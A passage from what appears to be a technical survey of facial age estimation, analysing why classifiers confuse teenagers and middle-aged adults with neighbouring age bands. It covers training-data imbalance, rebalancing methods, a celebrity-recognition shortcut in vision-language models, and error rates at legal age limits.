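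Some people also look older or younger than they are. The first six programs in the NIST test overestimated Kalina's age in nearly every picture, often by about five years. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports that Idemia's error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years when its program also received an earlier photograph of the same person and their age in it. The earlier photograph lets a program correct for how old that person usually looks, but it also rules out any age below the one in the photograph. This result covers people in general, and the method may help less with adolescents, because a photograph taken at 10 gives little sign of whether a child will enter puberty early or late.

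## Why is middle age confused with the bands on both sides?

Athar and colleagues attribute large errors after 45 to slow change and growing differences between people. For the same reasons, no sharp change marks a 40th or 45th birthday, where designers often put a boundary. The resulting mistakes depend on how the bands are drawn. With three bands, classifiers wrongly place people from both sides in the middle one. With the common five bands, they mostly mistake middle-aged people for 21- to 44-year-olds.

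### Slow change with no landmark

Faces begin to age visibly between 20 and 30. The skin loses collagen and gets thinner. Fat, which lies evenly under young skin, gathers in separate pockets and sags. Bone recedes around the eyes, in the upper jaw and beside the chin, so the tissue above it has less support. The lips thin, the tip of the nose droops, and the ears lengthen by about a fifth of a millimetre a year.

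To measure how these changes add up, Windhager, Mitteroecker and colleagues (2019) scanned the faces of 32 men and 56 women in Croatia, aged 26 to 90, and recorded 585 points on each for *Facial aging trajectories*. The average man's face kept changing in much the same direction throughout adult life. The average woman's did so from about 35 to 50, then changed direction sharply, mainly because the lower jaw lost bone after menopause. This shift is the nearest thing to a clear marker of age in the study, but it occurs only in women and comes too late to help with a boundary at 40 or 45.

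Age accounted for 7% of the differences in face shape among the men and 15% among women under 55. Even on a scale measuring only how men's faces change shape with age, it accounted for only 38% of the variation. Assuming the men's ages were spread evenly, a man's position on that scale typically differed from the average for his age by the equivalent of about 20 years of ageing. For women under 55, the same calculation gives about ten years. A single measure of face shape would therefore be a very poor guide to whether a man is 35 or 50. Programs do much better because they combine many cues, including wrinkles and skin colour, which Windhager and colleagues left out.

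Skin changes gradually too. In a study of Chinese women, *Explainable deep learning reveals a stagewise temporal deterioration*, skin was lightest at about 25 and darkened fastest at about 39 or 40. Even then, the fitted curve fell by less than 0.2 units a year on a 100-unit lightness scale. Unevenness of colour began changing at a different rate at about 35, and the number of dark spots peaked at about 48. The exact ages depend on which smooth curves the researchers fitted, but they span more than a decade.

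The same sign can also mean different things in different faces. *Facial cues to age perception using three-dimensional analysis* divides Japanese women into four groups by how their faces change. In three of them, the older women had fuller lower faces than the younger ones, while in the fourth they had hollow cheeks. Extra weight also tends to make young adults look older and older people look younger, and the effect reverses somewhere around middle age.

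### The same age, but not the same face

The Dunedin study in New Zealand has followed about 1,000 people born in the same year. Four raters who did not know the participants' age sorted photographs of them at 45 into five-year ranges, from 20–24 up to 70 and over. *Intimate Partner Violence and Lower Relationship Quality*, which uses these ratings, reports that the raters' consistency was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. Since everyone in the photographs was 45, this agreement reflects visible differences in how old people looked for their age.

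Some of those differences reflect health. In *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans*, people whose blood showed signs of faster ageing at 38 tended to look older at 45. The correlation was 0.35, so the blood test accounted for about 12% of the variation in how old they looked.

A 45-year-old is also at the lower edge of the 45 to 64 band, so even a program with no bias would put about half of the Dunedin members in the band below.

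Comparing twins gives some idea of how much of this variation is inherited. Gunn, Rexbye and colleagues (2009), in *Why Some Women Look Young for Their Age*, showed photographs of 102 pairs of Danish twin sisters, aged 59 to 81, to an average of 71 people each. The women wore no make-up, and the pictures hid their hair and clothes. Judged ages were much more alike in identical twins (a correlation of 0.61) than in non-identical twins (0.11). From this, Gunn and colleagues estimated that genes account for 61% of the variation in how old the women looked, with an uncertainty range of 41% to 74%.

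The rest comes from sun, smoking, illness and chance. In the 14 identical pairs who differed most, the younger-looking sisters looked 64 on average and the older-looking ones 70. In the 14 most different non-identical pairs, the averages were 64 and 76. Gunn and colleagues picked these pairs for their differences, so the gaps are extremes, but six years is still a large gap between women with the same genes and the same age. Wrinkles, thin lips and grey hair did most to make women look old for their age, and sun damage aged their looks mainly by causing wrinkles. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Face It*, an announcement of another twin study, describes visible differences between identical twins whose smoking histories differed by as little as five years.

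It is less clear when in adult life the differences are greatest. *Heterogeneity of Aging in Human Populations* (Han, 2019) estimated facial age from three-dimensional scans and found that people of the same age differed by about six years either way, with larger deviations after 40. *Three-dimensional facial-image analysis to predict heterogeneity of the human ageing rate* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later study from the same group, scanned about 5,000 Han Chinese people and concluded that the differences peak in middle age. Its network came within 2.8 years of the correct age on average, so part of the earlier six-year spread was probably error in the method. Both studies found that variation grows as people enter middle age, but together they leave open whether it keeps growing after that.

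### How well people judge adults

People find adults' ages hard to judge for the same reasons. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh hid celebrity photographs among their annotators' tasks, and the average annotator was off by 7.22 years. By the recall formula, an error of that size would put 36% of people in a 20-year band into a neighbouring one. On average, an annotator's worst guess was off by nearly 29 years.

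Kuprashevich and Tolstykh also plotted error against the age of the person in the picture, for their own program, MiVOLO, and for the annotators. Both became less accurate as age increased, and their errors varied more. MiVOLO was more accurate than the annotators at most ages, but the shared trend suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the faces themselves.

A 2013 study by Hu Han, Otto and Jain, cited by Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, had similar results. People were off by 4.7 years on the family photographs of FG-NET, but by 7.4 years when children aged 15 and under were excluded, close to their error of 7.2 years on police photographs. A program was off by 4.6 years on FG-NET and 5.1 on the police photographs, so people came close to matching it only when the pictures included many children.

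Judges also disagree with each other, and more training cannot remove that disagreement from the labels. Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, tried to separate it from the networks' own uncertainty. They used APPA-REAL, in which about 38 people guessed the age of each face, and trained networks to predict the average and spread of those guesses. They measured the networks' own uncertainty by running several versions on the same face and checking how much the answers varied.

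The predicted spread of human guesses stayed at about 4.2 years on average, however many photographs the networks had learned from. This is less informative than it looks, because Foitos and colleagues trained the networks to reproduce the measured spread and every training set had the same mix of ages, so the average was unlikely to change much. With one of the methods, the networks' own uncertainty fell by about half as the training set grew from 5% of the photographs to all of them.

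If guesses for a face follow a bell curve with a spread of 4.2 years, and the face looks 49 on average, about one person in six will guess an age under 45. Foitos and colleagues found strong disagreement about elderly faces and little about a young adult's. But they discuss only four example faces, too few to show when in adulthood disagreement starts to rise.

Judges can agree on an age and still be wrong. Averaging 38 guesses removes most of the random disagreement but none of the error they share, so four hundred annotators would not have come much closer to Marcia Cross's age than the 43 described earlier.

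### Mistakes that land in the middle

A classifier can mistake people in a middle band for members of the band on either side, and people in those bands for members of the middle one. If the errors in each direction were equal in number, they would lower the middle band's recall and precision equally. In dima806's three-band classifier, the middle band has good recall but poor precision because the classifier wrongly puts more people into the band than it wrongly leaves out.

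Suppose each of three bands has 1,000 people, and the classifier puts 200 people on the wrong side of each boundary. In the balanced case, 100 cross in each direction. In the other case, 150 cross into the middle band and 50 cross out of it.

| Band | Recall, balanced | Precision, balanced | Recall, drawn to the middle | Precision, drawn to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOUNG | 90% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
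| MIDDLE | 80% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| OLD | 90% | 90% | 85% | 94% |

The pull towards the middle raises MIDDLE's recall by ten points and lowers its precision by five, but overall accuracy is 86.7% with or without it.

dima806's figures look much like the right-hand side of this table. MIDDLE had a recall of 92.5% and a precision of 81.6%, and in the recovered matrix four or five YOUNG faces went to MIDDLE for every one that went the other way. At the boundary with OLD the ratio was only about one and a half to one. The suspected duplicates in the test set would have helped most with OLD faces, so the pull there could be stronger on new photographs.

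One would expect this pull towards the middle when a photograph gives little information about age. A guess near the middle of the range is then the safest because it can't be very far off, so estimates for both young and old people move towards the middle (regression to the mean).

The centre is different in the five-band scheme. Half of the 19,016 people in the *Age-Classification-SigLIP2* report are younger than about 34, if ages are spread evenly within the bands. An estimate that moves towards the centre therefore moves towards the mid-thirties, so a 50-year-old who is hard to judge falls into the 21 to 44 band.

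The published totals show this happening at the age of 45. The classifier placed at least 538 people aged 45 to 64 in bands under 45, and at most 327 people under 45 in the 45 to 64 band. If its errors were unbiased, it would probably have placed more people too high than too low at this boundary, because the collection has more than twice as many photographs per year of age in the 21 to 44 band as in the 45 to 64 band. As a result, precision is higher than recall in the 45 to 64 band, which is the reverse of the three-band pattern.

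### Do language models judge the middle-aged better?

Among adults, the widest gap that Ren and colleagues describe between language models and specialised models is at ages 35 to 64. Language models are off by 4 to 6 years in that range, and specialised models often by more than 10. But the chart behind this comparison covers only the 15 models with the lowest overall error, and only three of those are specialised.

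An error above 10 years is also not typical of specialised software in general. SwinAge's error was at most 4.44 years for people over 45, and the six programs in the NIST table above were off by 3.0 to 4.6 years at age 45. Those tests used official photographs, which are easier than pictures from the web, but they show that middle-aged faces hold enough information for a specialised program to estimate age well. Much of the gap probably comes from weak models among the publicly downloadable ones.

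Ren and colleagues suggest that the language models' advantage may come partly from being misled less by cosmetic treatments, as well as from context and the recognition of celebrities.

Context probably adds little when the face is visible. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh tested MiVOLO on celebrity pictures, and its error was 4.15 years with only the face, 6.66 with only the body and 4.09 with both. Bodies and clothes evidently reveal a lot about age, but most of it repeats what the face already shows. A language model might still get more from the background, but that could not have helped it much with AgeDB, the benchmark's largest source of pictures, because AgeDB consists of cropped faces.

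Hair, make-up and clothes can also give a misleading impression of age. The Danish twins in Gunn and colleagues' study looked 4.16 years younger in passport-type photographs, which showed all three, than in plain pictures of their faces. Women who dyed their hair looked 1.69 years younger in the passport-type pictures but no younger in the plain ones.

These figures are also the best available evidence on the cosmetic explanation, although they come from human judges and women over 59, and don't cover cosmetic surgery. If everyone aged 35 to 64 dyed their hair, and this misled only specialised models, it would explain less than two years of the roughly five-year gap. Surgery may have larger effects, but too few people have had it to change the average much, except perhaps among film stars.

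### Recognising the person instead of judging the age

If the celebrity explanation is right and language models benefit from recognising people, their advantage should be largest on famous faces. This can be tested with the benchmark's own results. The table compares the average error of all 12 language models with that of the five best specialised models on the five collections made up mainly of adults.

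| Collection | People shown | Language models | Five best specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACD | Celebrities | 5.87 years | 6.70 years |
| IMDB-WIKI | Celebrities | 6.15 years | 6.32 years |
| AgeDB | Celebrities | 7.00 years | 7.12 years |
| AFAD | Asian users of a social network | 6.50 years | 6.21 years |
| MORPH | People in police photographs | 5.29 years | 4.94 years |

The language models did slightly better on all three celebrity collections and slightly worse on the other two. That fits the explanation, but the differences are less than a year and most of the collections supplied only 100 pictures. DEX, one of the five specialised models, was also trained on IMDB-WIKI. On these figures, recognition might account for a few months of the advantage, but certainly not five years.

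Recognising someone can also make a model's estimate worse. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes an "identity shortcut", in which the model recognises the person in the photograph and gives the age it learned for them, usually their age when its training data ended. Google's Gemma 3 put the actor Will Smith at 50 in a picture taken when he was 32. Adding heavy visual noise did not change that estimate, but it did change the estimate for a stranger.

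To measure the effect, Imgrund and colleagues compared six language models with MiVOLO, whose training data probably included few celebrities. For each language model, they subtracted its average disagreement with MiVOLO on randomly chosen pictures from its average disagreement on celebrities it could name. The difference was 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.16 for Gemma 3 and less than half a year for the other four. One of those four, Qwen 3.5, disagreed with MiVOLO by nearly eight years on both sets. The researchers suspect that it tries to identify everybody, which would hide the effect.

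They then suppressed the shortcut in the five models whose inner workings they could alter. While the model processed a picture, they shifted its internal activity away from the pattern typical of people it recognised and towards the pattern typical of people it did not recognise. The table shows the average error in years before and after this change.

| Model | AgeDB, before | AgeDB, after | FG-NET, before | FG-NET, after |
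|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 |

On AgeDB's celebrities, four of the five models became more accurate when the identity shortcut was suppressed. They should have become less accurate if their accuracy had come from recognizing people. Gemma 4, the most accurate of the five at the start, did get slightly worse, so a strong model may gain a little from knowing who someone is. That matters for the benchmark because its winner was a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini showed the largest effect of identity, but Imgrund and colleagues could not suppress the shortcut in it because Google does not release the model's weights.

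The improvement on FG-NET is harder to explain, because nobody in that collection is famous. Imgrund and colleagues think the models mistake private people for celebrities, but their own test found no sign of this shortcut in Gemma 3 on any of the FG-NET pictures. Gemma 3's error there still fell by 25%, the largest relative improvement in the table. The adjustment must do something besides remove mistaken identities, such as correct a general tendency to guess too high or too low.

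Imgrund and colleagues do not break their results down by age, so we can't tell from them how much the shortcut contributes between 35 and 64. But a remembered age is usually higher than the star's age in an old photograph, so the shortcut should move pictures of young stars into middle-aged bands. For example, Gemma 3's answer of 50 for Will Smith at 32 would move him from the 21 to 44 band to the 45 to 64 band.

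## How much of the gap comes from uneven training data?

Uneven training data probably cause at least a third of the cases where the five-band classifier mistakes teenagers for adults, and about two fifths of those where it mistakes people aged 45 to 64 for younger adults. These estimates come from a simple model of how a classifier handles ambiguous faces. Most of the other mistakes would remain even with perfectly even data, because people of different ages can look alike. Published attempts at rebalancing have narrowed the gap but not closed it. They mainly improve accuracy for ages that are rare in the data, and often reduce it somewhat for the common ones.

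### The ages in the main collections

About half of the faces in FairFace and UTKFace belong to people aged 20 to 39, according to the counts in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*.

| Band | FairFace training images | Per year of age | UTKFace images | Per year of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 12,200 (14%) | 1,220 | 3,330 (14%) | 333 |
| 10–19 | 9,103 (10%) | 910 | 1,551 (6%) | 155 |
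| 20–39 | 44,848 (52%) | 2,242 | 11,911 (49%) | 596 |
| 40–59 | 16,972 (20%) | 849 | 4,555 (19%) | 228 |
| 60+ | 3,621 (4%) | – | 2,738 (11%) | – |

Kärkkäinen and Joo adjusted the number of pictures they collected from each country to balance race. The ages therefore mostly reflect who appears in photographs on Flickr, although the paper's title describes the dataset as balanced by race, gender and age.

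Other collections are more lopsided. *GroupFace* (Zhang, Shou and colleagues, 2024) describes MIVIA, a set of 575,073 web pictures in which 88.7% of the people are 18 to 65, 6.3% are older, 4.4% are 13 to 17 and 0.6% are 12 or younger. The training set in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) has 191,500 pictures from IMDB-WIKI, with 7,149 for the most common year of age and one for the rarest. The oldest label is 186 years, so some of the rare ages are errors.

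The 19,016 photographs behind prithivMLmods's five-band report include about twice as many people per year of age in the 21 to 44 band as in either neighbouring band. There are about 417 per year of age from 21 to 44, compared with 222 from 13 to 20 and 189 from 45 to 64. The 0 to 12 band has about 169. These are the report's test images, but they are probably the training images too, as explained earlier.

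### Why the more crowded side wins at a boundary

As described earlier for teenagers, a classifier tends to predict whichever age was more common among similar faces in its training data. This moves its effective cutoff between two age bands away from the official boundary and into the band with fewer training images.

To calculate how far, suppose a network reduces each photograph to one number, x, the person's true age plus an error. The errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ on both sides of the boundary. People are spread evenly over the ages near the boundary, with n₁ per year below it and n₂ per year above it. The network learned from this same mix and makes as few mistakes as possible.

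Take the boundary at 21, and write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Among the people whose photographs give the number x, those under 21 are proportional to

n₁ × Φ((21 − x) / σ)

and those aged 21 or over are proportional to

n₂ × [1 − Φ((21 − x) / σ)]

The classifier should answer with whichever is larger, so its cut c lies where the two are equal:

Φ((21 − c) / σ) = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

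With 222 teenagers and 417 adults per year, the right-hand side is 0.65. In a normal distribution, 65% of the area lies below the point 0.39 standard deviations above the mean. SwinAge's average error of 2.07 years at ages 15 to 20 corresponds to a σ of about 2.6 years, so the cut moves about one year (0.39 × 2.6) into the teenage band. As a result, a person who looks like a typical 20-year-old is classified as 21 or older.

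The table applies the model to the numbers in the report, with three possible cuts.

| Cut | Teenagers placed too high | Adults aged 21–44 placed too low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0, fewest mistakes | 361 (20%) | 253 (2.5%) | 614 |
| 21.0, the official boundary | 231 (13%) | 432 (4.3%) | 663 |
| 22.75, both bands count equally | 86 (5%) | 892 (8.9%) | 978 |

Moving the cut from 21 to 20 misclassifies 130 more teenagers as adults and 179 fewer adults as teenagers. Those 130 are 36% of all teenagers misclassified as adults with the cut at 20. This share does not depend on σ, because the errors that already occur with the cut at 21 and the extra errors from moving it grow by the same proportion as σ increases.

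The real classifier errs towards adults even more than the model does. It put at least 473 teenagers in too old a band and at most 191 adults in too young a band, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 in the model. For the model to match the classifier's ratio, the collection would need about five and a half times as many people per year of age just above 21 as just below. That is possible if most of the adults are in their twenties, and uneven numbers would then explain nearly two thirds of the teenagers placed too high. This is a guess, because the report doesn't give ages within bands.

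The model fits better at the age-45 boundary. Using SwinAge's error of 3.75 years, it predicts that the boundary shifts up by 2.3 years and that the classifier places about 614 people from the 45 to 64 band in a younger band. The published totals imply that the actual number is between 538 and 637. Without the shift, the model would predict about 355.

Developers can move the cut back without retraining by dividing each band's probability by that band's share of the training images and picking the largest result. This is a form of logit adjustment, a 2021 technique by Menon and colleagues that *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) cites among earlier work on uneven data. The 16-year-old in the first example had a probability of 0.45 for the 13 to 20 band and 0.49 for 21 to 44. Dividing, then rescaling so that all five bands add up to 1, changes these to 0.77 and 0.15, so the classifier picks the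 correct band.

But the correction treats all bands as equally common, as in the last row of the table. It would correctly classify 275 more teenagers and misclassify 639 more adults, and about a third of the people labelled 13 to 20 would then be adults.

There is some direct evidence that networks learn to favor the age bands that are more common in their training data. One sign of this is an accuracy higher than the average recall. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, Google's PaliGemma had an accuracy of 49.8% and an average recall of 55% on FairFace before it was trained on that dataset, and 80% and 74% afterward. The comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o showed a similar difference (77.4% and 71%) although the researchers had not trained it on FairFace.

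### Estimates that drift towards the middle

Systems that estimate age in years have a second problem, which balancing the training data does not remove. Many are trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the system predicts the average age of all the people who look alike.

Suppose a network cannot tell apart three people aged 15, 17 and 22. If it is trained on squared error, its best estimate for all three is their average, 18. This overestimates the youngest by three years and underestimates the oldest by four, even though there is one person of each age and the average error is zero. A network trained on absolute error would estimate 17, the middle age, which also overestimates the youngest and underestimates the oldest.

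When the training data has equal numbers of images for each age, this drift is strongest at the youngest and oldest ages, where look-alikes can only be older or only be younger, respectively. This helps explain why SwinAge, which has a limit of 75, underestimates the ages of people near 75. If the data is also uneven, estimates drift further towards the ages with the most images.

Athar and colleagues measured this drift on eight collections and reported bias by age for seven of them, each time after further training on that collection.

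| Collection | Bias under 20, years | Bias at 60 and over, years | Spread of estimates (variance) relative to true ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ID photographs | +0.30 | −2.23 | 97.3% |
| MORPH | +0.82 | −3.51 | 97.6% |
| UTKFace | +0.96 | −3.88 | 93.1% |
| APPA-REAL | +3.81 | −4.81 | 86.0% |
| AgeDB | +4.77 | −3.74 | 82.4% |
| CACD | +5.78 | −8.82 | 91.8% |

The seventh collection, FG-NET, had a bias of +0.97 years for people under 20. Its bias for people 60 and over was −14.11 years, but that figure comes from a single mislabelled picture. Excluding that figure, the bias ranges from +0.3 to +5.8 years for the young and from −2.2 to −8.8 years for the old, and it changes sign at about 30 to 40. Age estimates for teenagers and middle-aged people therefore shift towards the 21 to 44 band.

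On AgeDB, the overall bias was only −0.08 years. But if the bias of +4.77 years held for ages 13 to 20, about 60% or more of them would fall in the next older band, according to the recall formula.

The two collections with the least bias under 20, national ID and MORPH, consist of plain frontal photographs. Fewer people look alike in clearer pictures, so there is less to average. CACD's extreme figures have at least two possible causes. Athar and colleagues point to how celebrities style themselves. CACD also covers only ages 14 to 62, so its "60 and over" group consists of the three oldest ages in the collection, where the drift should be greatest.

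Averaging only partly explains SwinAge's errors. Its training starts with squared error and gradually switches to a penalty that largely ignores very large errors, which reduces the influence of wrong labels. However, its measured bias of −2.23 years at 60 and over is consistent with its errors at the pension age, from which the recall formula gives a bias of about −2.7 years.

### What rebalancing achieves

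The simplest remedies make rare ages count for more during training. Yang and colleagues compared several on AgeDB. The training set had between one and 353 pictures per year of age, while the test set was balanced. The table shows the average error in years, with ages grouped by how many training pictures they had.

| Training method | Over 100 pictures | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
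| Standard | 6.62 | 9.55 | 13.67 | 7.77 |
| Resampling with blended faces | 7.39 | 8.65 | 12.28 | 8.16 |
| Weights of 1/n | 7.31 | 8.81 | 11.62 | 7.97 |
| Weights of 1/√n | 7.16 | 8.80 | 11.20 | 7.81 |
| 1/√n with smoothed counts | 6.98 | 8.86 | 10.89 | 7.67 |
| The same, plus smoothed features | 7.01 | 8.24 | 10.79 | 7.55 |

The resampling method drops some pictures of common ages and creates new ones for rare ages by blending two faces and averaging their ages. It made the overall result worse. Yang and colleagues argue that the blended images, which look like double exposures, are not meaningful examples.

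Weighting multiplies the penalty for each picture by 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of training pictures of that age. The 1/n weights reduced the error at the rarest ages by two years and raised it at the common ages by 0.7 years. The 1/√n weights did slightly better at all three levels, perhaps because very large weights make the network depend on a few pictures.

Smoothing takes account of neighbouring ages. If a collection has no 71-year-olds but plenty of people aged 70 and 72, a network can still learn what 71 looks like. Yang and colleagues tested this idea on a collection of faces and a collection of 100 kinds of object, which they gave the same uneven distribution. For the objects, error was closely tied to the number of training pictures (a correlation of −0.76). The link was weaker for ages (−0.47), but it strengthened to −0.83 when they replaced each count with a weighted average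 over nearby ages. They used these smoothed counts to set the weights.

They also smoothed the network's internal description of faces across neighbouring ages. Without this step, the description of 30-year-olds in a network trained on IMDB-WIKI was closer to its description of one-year-olds than to its description of 17-year-olds. The training data included so few small children that the network applied what it had learned from the most common ages to them. Some of the programs described earlier that mistook babies for adults may have had the same problem.

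Using both kinds of smoothing reduced the difference in error between the rarest and most common ages on AgeDB from 7.1 to 3.8 years. On IMDB-WIKI, it reduced the error at the rarest ages only from 26.3 to 22.2 years. *RankSim* (2022), which also trains the network to order faces by age in its internal representation, reached 21.4 years. Impossible labels such as 186 may account for part of the remaining error, and no training method can fix those. The rarest ages are also mostly early childhood and extreme old age, so these results are weak evidence about errors for a 16-year-old or a 50-year-old.

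Zhang and colleagues report results for teenagers. Their system, GroupFace, sorts faces into four age groups. It is trained to keep each face an extra distance, called a margin, from the groups the face does not belong to. A program finds a suitable margin for each group by trial and error. On UTKFace, teenagers were the rarest group and received the largest margin. The table shows the average error in years for GroupFace and for a simpler version of it.

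| Ages | UTKFace, simpler version | UTKFace, GroupFace | MIVIA, simpler version | MIVIA, GroupFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 5.24 | 4.49 | 6.86 | 3.78 |
| 13–17 | 8.45 | 5.91 | 3.23 | 2.31 |
| 18–65 | 4.11 | 4.08 | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| 66+ | 6.22 | 4.63 | 3.81 | 2.56 |

Every group improved, including adults. But part of the gain comes from a better network, since the simpler version lacked several design improvements as well as the margins. When Zhang and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed only the margins, the error for teenagers on UTKFace fell from 8.78 years with no margin to 7.09 with the same margin for every group, and to 5.81 with separate margins. More than half of that drop came from the uniform margin, which did not depend on how many people were in each group.

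An error of nearly six years is still larger than the width of the 13 to 17 band, so a classifier with that error would place most teenagers outside the band. The smaller errors on MIVIA are hard to interpret because another network produced that dataset's age labels.

Newer methods can still improve accuracy at some ages while reducing it at others. *AgeMoVLE*, from 2026, combines the estimates of five models that handle images and text. A small network trained on UTKFace decides how much weight each model gets for a given face. On CAF, a collection it had not trained on, it improved most over a plain average of the five models at ages 0 to 6 and 20 to 29, but did worse than that average from age 40 upwards. On MORPH, it improved at 15 to 19 and again did worse from 40 upwards. *AgeMoVLE* attributes the losses on MORPH to the difference in age mix between UTKFace and MORPH, which is an adults-only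 collection.

Other recent work changes the training procedure. *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression* (2025) adapts a technique that looks for network settings where small changes to them barely raise the error. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to multimodal language models and tests them on Yang and colleagues' versions of AgeDB and IMDB-WIKI. The models must answer with only a number, so differences in written reasoning cannot affect the comparison.

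Combining collections can supply more pictures of rare ages, but it can also make a classifier less accurate. When Athar and colleagues trained one version of SwinAge on six public collections and their own, it was less accurate on every collection than a version trained for that collection alone. On the national ID photographs, its error was 3.47 years rather than 2.94. Altered copies of existing pictures are cheaper than new ones, but *Fair and accurate age prediction using distribution aware data curation* warns that some of them may reinforce a bias already in the data. The paper uses the network's certainty about each picture to improve the choice of copies.

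### Gaps that remain when the numbers are even

Balancing the test set affects the measured accuracy but doesn't change what the network learned. Yang and colleagues used balanced test sets but unbalanced training sets, so the large errors they found at rare ages are not evidence that gaps remain after balanced training. SwinAge had few training images of people under five or over 70, yet it was most accurate for the youngest children, so the shortage of images did not make their ages hard to estimate.

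The three-band classifier with the probable duplicates is closer to a test of balanced training, and its recall still ranged from 85% to 93%. But duplicates add no new faces, so only the number of images was balanced.

A better experiment would train on equal numbers of different people at every age. *BalancedFace*, a training set from *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), partly does this, but for classifying gender rather than age. Training on it instead of FairFace raised the share of women aged 60 to 69 correctly classified as women from 57.9% to 63.2%, still well below the 78.5% it achieved for white women of all ages.

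More data of the same kind does not even out accuracy across the age bands either. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained their network on 9,000 faces, on 18,000 and on the full FairFace training set, then tested it on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The table shows the share of people it put in the correct band.

| Age | 9,000 faces | 18,000 faces | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 66.2% | 70.0% | 80.1% |
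| 10–29 | 61.1% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| 30–49 | 36.1% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| 50+ | 39.4% | 41.0% | 46.2% |

Accuracy improved for every group, but the gap between young children and people aged 30 to 49 grew from 30 to 37 percentage points. Children under 10 make up only 14% of FairFace's training images, yet the network was most accurate for them at all three sizes.

prithivMLmods's eight-band classifier also shows how little the counts can matter. Its report covers 1,181 people aged 11 to 20 and 1,010 aged 31 to 40, in bands of equal width, but recall was 84.7% for the first and 66.8% for the second.

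In MORPH, age estimates were less accurate for teenagers than for adults, even though each teenage year appears to have more pictures. Zhang and colleagues put about 20% of the pictures in the 13 to 17 group, which must cover only ages 16 and 17 because the collection starts at 16. If that share is right, each of those two ages has about six times as many pictures as a typical year between 18 and 65. The simpler version of their system was off by 3.21 years for these teenagers, compared with 2.16 years for adults.

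The same uneven data also do less harm to a more accurate classifier. In the boundary model, both the shift and the number of people it misplaces are proportional to σ, the spread of the errors. The published results for three public models almost certainly come from the same 19,016 photographs. The difference in recall between the 21 to 44 band and the 13 to 20 band was 27 percentage points for the March 2025 model, 13 for *MetaCLIP-2-Age-Range-Estimator* and 12 for prithivMLmods's higher-resolution model. A change in the number of people in each band cannot explain that improvement, though memorisation may explain some of it.

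## What happens when a band decides what a person may do?

When a website or a government office uses a person's face to estimate their age, an error near a legal age limit can let a minor into a service for adults or refuse an adult something the law allows. How often each happens depends on whether the program tends to guess too old or too young and where the operator sets the cutoff, so the average error in years doesn't predict either rate.

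Many mistakes between neighbouring bands don't change what a person may do. Few rules depend on whether a person is 44 or 45, so a 50-year-old whom a classifier puts in the 21 to 44 band seldom loses anything. Mistakes matter more for adolescents and people around 60, because limits at 13, 16, 18 and 60 control access to social media, restricted goods and pensions. Services that check age usually estimate it in years and compare the estimate with the limit, which amounts to using two bands. Some developers in the NIST test also supplied a function that only checks whether a person is over the limit, but Hanaoka and colleagues found that it did no better.

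### Equal average errors, unequal decisions

Suppose one program overestimates everyone's age by three years and another underestimates it by three. Both have a mean absolute error of three years. If the minimum age is 18, the first program passes every 15-, 16- and 17-year-old as an adult, while the second refuses every adult aged 18 to 20.

Real programs also differ in this way. The table uses photographs from US immigration offices.

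| Program | MAE at ages 18–24 | 17-year-olds judged 25 or older |
|---|---|---|
| ROC 001 | 3.2 years | 6.8% |
| Czech Technical University 001 | 3.2 years | 14.8% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 3.2 years | 16.9% |
| Yoti 001 | 4.1 years | 11.0% |

The first three have the same average error, but Neurotechnology's program makes the dangerous mistake two and a half times as often as ROC's. Yoti's has a larger average error than Neurotechnology's but makes that mistake less often. A 17-year-old passes as 25 only if the program overestimates by at least seven years. The average error is a poor measure of those few cases because it mixes them with small errors and underestimates. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore call MAE unsuitable for judging age checks.

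### Limits at 5, 18 and 60 in India

Athar and colleagues tested SwinAge at three ages that matter in India's identity system. Children under five can enrol with a photograph alone, without fingerprints or iris scans. At 18 people can vote and drive, and at 60 they can claim certain pensions.

Under an exact rule with a limit of 18, a person estimated to be 17.9 counts as a minor and one estimated to be 18.0 counts as an adult. Athar and colleagues compared this rule with two that leave a margin on each side of the limit. If the estimate falls within the margin, the program gives no answer and someone checks documents instead. The first rule sets the margin at a tenth of the limit, which is 0.5, 1.8 and 6 years for limits of 5, 18 and 60. The second uses the smallest margin that keeps wrongful acceptances to 1%, which was 0.3, 2.9 and 2.7 years for the same limits.

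| Mistake | Exact rule | Margin of a tenth | Margin set for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 5 or over, judged under 5 | 1.47% | 0.77% | 1% at most |
| Under 5, judged 5 or over | 4.95% | 2.13% | 3.00% |
| Under 18, judged 18 or over | 5.67% | 2.15% | 1% at most |
| 18 or over, judged under 18 | 2.35% | 0.78% | 0.38% |
| Under 60, judged 60 or over | 2.59% | 0.17% | 1% at most |
| 60 or over, judged under 60 | 21.39% | 3.59% | 11.04% |

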